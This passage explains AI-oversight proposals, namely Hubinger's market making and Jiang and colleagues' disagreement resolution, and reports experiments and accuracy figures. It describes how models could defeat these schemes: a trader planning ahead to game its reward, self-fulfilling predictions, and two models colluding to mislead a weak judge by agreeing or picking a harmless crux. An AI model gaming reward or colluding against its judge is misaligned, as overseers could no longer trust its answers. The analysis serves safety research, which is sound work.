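The market maker would have done better to start at 0.90. Once it has learned to do so, the trader gains nothing by mentioning the ferry, because the market maker's prediction already accounts for the bus coming up as well. If an argument could still change the judge's final view, the trader would profit by making it, and the market maker would reduce its penalty by accounting for it in advance. Training should therefore settle where no argument the trader can find moves the prediction. Developers then keep the market maker and discard the trader.

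The name comes from prediction markets. Suppose a share costs 60 cents and pays $1 if an event happens. Someone who could raise the event's probability to 90% would buy shares and gain an average of 30 cents on each. So if people are free to influence the event and the price stays at 60 cents, probably nobody can find a profitable way to influence it. In Hubinger's proposal, the event is the judge's final belief, and people influence it with arguments.

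Hubinger wanted to include arguments that a debate would leave out. Two debaters present the two most convincing positions, whereas the market maker must account for any argument the trader might raise. The trader can gain by exposing its own earlier lies, and Hubinger suggests letting it question saved copies of itself to find those lies.

The method depends on both models optimizing only for the current step. A trader that planned ahead would swing the prediction back and forth. After the ferry, it could mention the bus (0.70), then Bali's beaches (0.50), and finally Bali's price (0.90). This would earn it 0.45 + 0.20 + 0.40 = 1.05 instead of 0.65. Hubinger sees the requirement as an advantage, because checking that a model doesn't plan beyond one step may be easier than checking that it doesn't plan beyond one debate.

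### Where market making could fail

A belief that no argument can change may still be false, because the judge might find a wrong argument more convincing than every reply to it. Debate also has this problem.

The judge may also need to read far more in market making than in debate. Suppose the task is to add 1,024 numbers, and the judge can check only sums of two. Recursive debate keeps halving the list and reaches a checkable sum in ten steps. In market making, nobody has to dispute a false total for half the list, so the judge can't trust such totals and needs all 1,023 additions. A reader of the proposal argued that, in complexity terms, market making is limited to NP while debate reaches PSPACE.

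Hubinger replied that the trader could cite the market maker's own predictions about smaller sums. If those are right, the judge only has to add two of them. This works for arithmetic, where each question breaks down into clearly simpler ones. Elsewhere the citations might go in a circle, as if the market maker's wrong answer to 8 − 5 supported its wrong answer to 2 + 5 and vice versa.

Predictions also may not settle. A trader might say that it picked two of 100 numbers at random, 20 and 30, and estimate that all 100 add up to 2,500, when it actually chose two of the largest and the total is about 1,000. Hubinger answers that a later argument can expose the trick, but for some questions there may always be another argument that changes the judge's view again. The market maker could also learn to make predictions that come true because people believe them, so Hubinger wants developers to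 verify that it, too, isn't planning ahead.

No test so far has included the training. In *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, Holmes (2024) built a toy version and showed that existing models could play both parts. In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) ran the exchange with 16 models on questions about facts, ethics and common sense, and compared the market maker's first answer with its last. Accuracy rose by an average of 6 to 10 percentage points for Alibaba's Qwen models, depending on the task. The average change ranged from −1 to 3 points for OpenAI's models and from −1 to 5 for Meta's Llama models.

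These figures provide little evidence about Hubinger's proposal because the experiment had no separate judge for the market maker to predict. It measured whether a model improves its own answer when a copy argues with it. The stopping rule was also loose. It ended the exchange once the last three predictions were within 0.2 of one another, so predictions of 0.42, 0.50 and 0.60 would end it even though they were still rising and had just crossed from no to yes.

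### Guiding two models to their disagreement

The trader's reward for changing minds resembles the debater's reward for persuasion, which Jiang and colleagues see as debate's basic flaw. Their alternative, disagreement resolution, borrows from human mediation. A mediator helps the parties find the crux, the premise or step on which their disagreement depends, without ruling on who is right. If Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali only because he thinks there is no transport to the glacier in March, the crux is whether there is any.

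No third model does the mediating. An automated sequence of prompts takes two strong models through these steps:

1. Each model answers the question independently. The process continues only if their answers differ.
2. Each model reads the other's answer and reasoning, lists every conflict between them, and says who has the stronger argument on each.
3. Each model keeps its answer or adopts the other's, restates its reasoning, and says how confident it is.
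4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until they agree, for up to five turns.
5. A weaker judge confirms or overrides the shared answer, or chooses between the two if they still differ.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two models had started with the right answer. They used two pairs of models, GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking, and two weak judges. The judges' average accuracy was:

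| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Standard debate | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 comparisons. Much of the difference comes from debate's low score, since choosing between the two models' answers at random would have been right half the time. Always trusting the stronger model of each pair would have scored 64.6%, better than any of the methods, though a judge wouldn't normally know which model was stronger.

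A second experiment addresses part of this objection. The researchers balanced the questions so that each model's initial answer was right about half the time. Always trusting the same model would therefore score about 50%. Disagreement resolution scored between 60% and 77% on two of the three question sets, so the discussion did more than favor the stronger model. On the hardest set, Humanity's Last Exam, it scored only 34% to 52%.

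The judge contributed very little. The models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, the judge for which Jiang and colleagues report this figure, accepted the shared answer in 605 of 607. Its accuracy was therefore roughly

T + Dq,

where T is the share of questions on which the models agree on the right answer, D is the share on which they still disagree, and q is the judge's chance of then choosing correctly. With D at 4%, replacing a judge who tosses a coin with a perfect one would add only two percentage points.

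So the result depends on whether the models persuade each other of the truth. Jiang and colleagues call a shared wrong answer an agreement trap. GPT-4o changed its answer especially often, switching from wrong to right in 50% of its recorded decisions and from right to wrong in 36%. On the original questions from Humanity's Last Exam, judges were right only about 38% of the time after its discussions with Claude, compared with 57% when they read the two models' separate cases. Stronger judges also did slightly better with debate, perhaps because they could learn something from the conflict itself.

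### What the models no longer have a reason to do

In a debate, Bob gains by exposing Alice's mistake. Under disagreement resolution, he can instead adopt her answer, and the judge will almost certainly accept it. If the two are cooperating to mislead the judge, they only have to agree.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow their instructions and reason reliably. They argue that a fundamentally dishonest model would defeat debate too. That argument is fair if both models are dishonest, but less so if only one is, because an honest debater has to keep defending the truth to the end. In a mediated discussion, an honest participant may give in to a persuasive falsehood, and then nobody presents the other side.

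Accuracy on one set of questions stayed between 67% and 68% whether the models were told to seek agreement or to resist it. But this did not test models that were trying to deceive.

The models in these experiments followed prompts and received no reward. Training them would require one, and each obvious choice has a problem. Rewarding agreement would teach the models to agree on anything. Rewarding them jointly for the judge's approval would invite the collusion that Irving and colleagues warned about in 2018. Rewarding correct answers would require questions whose answers are already known.

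Developers could keep the models as opponents and use mediation only to locate the crux, which the models would then debate before the judge. The judge would have less to read, and Bob would again gain by exposing a false claim. But the models would still choose the crux together, so they could collude to choose a harmless one.
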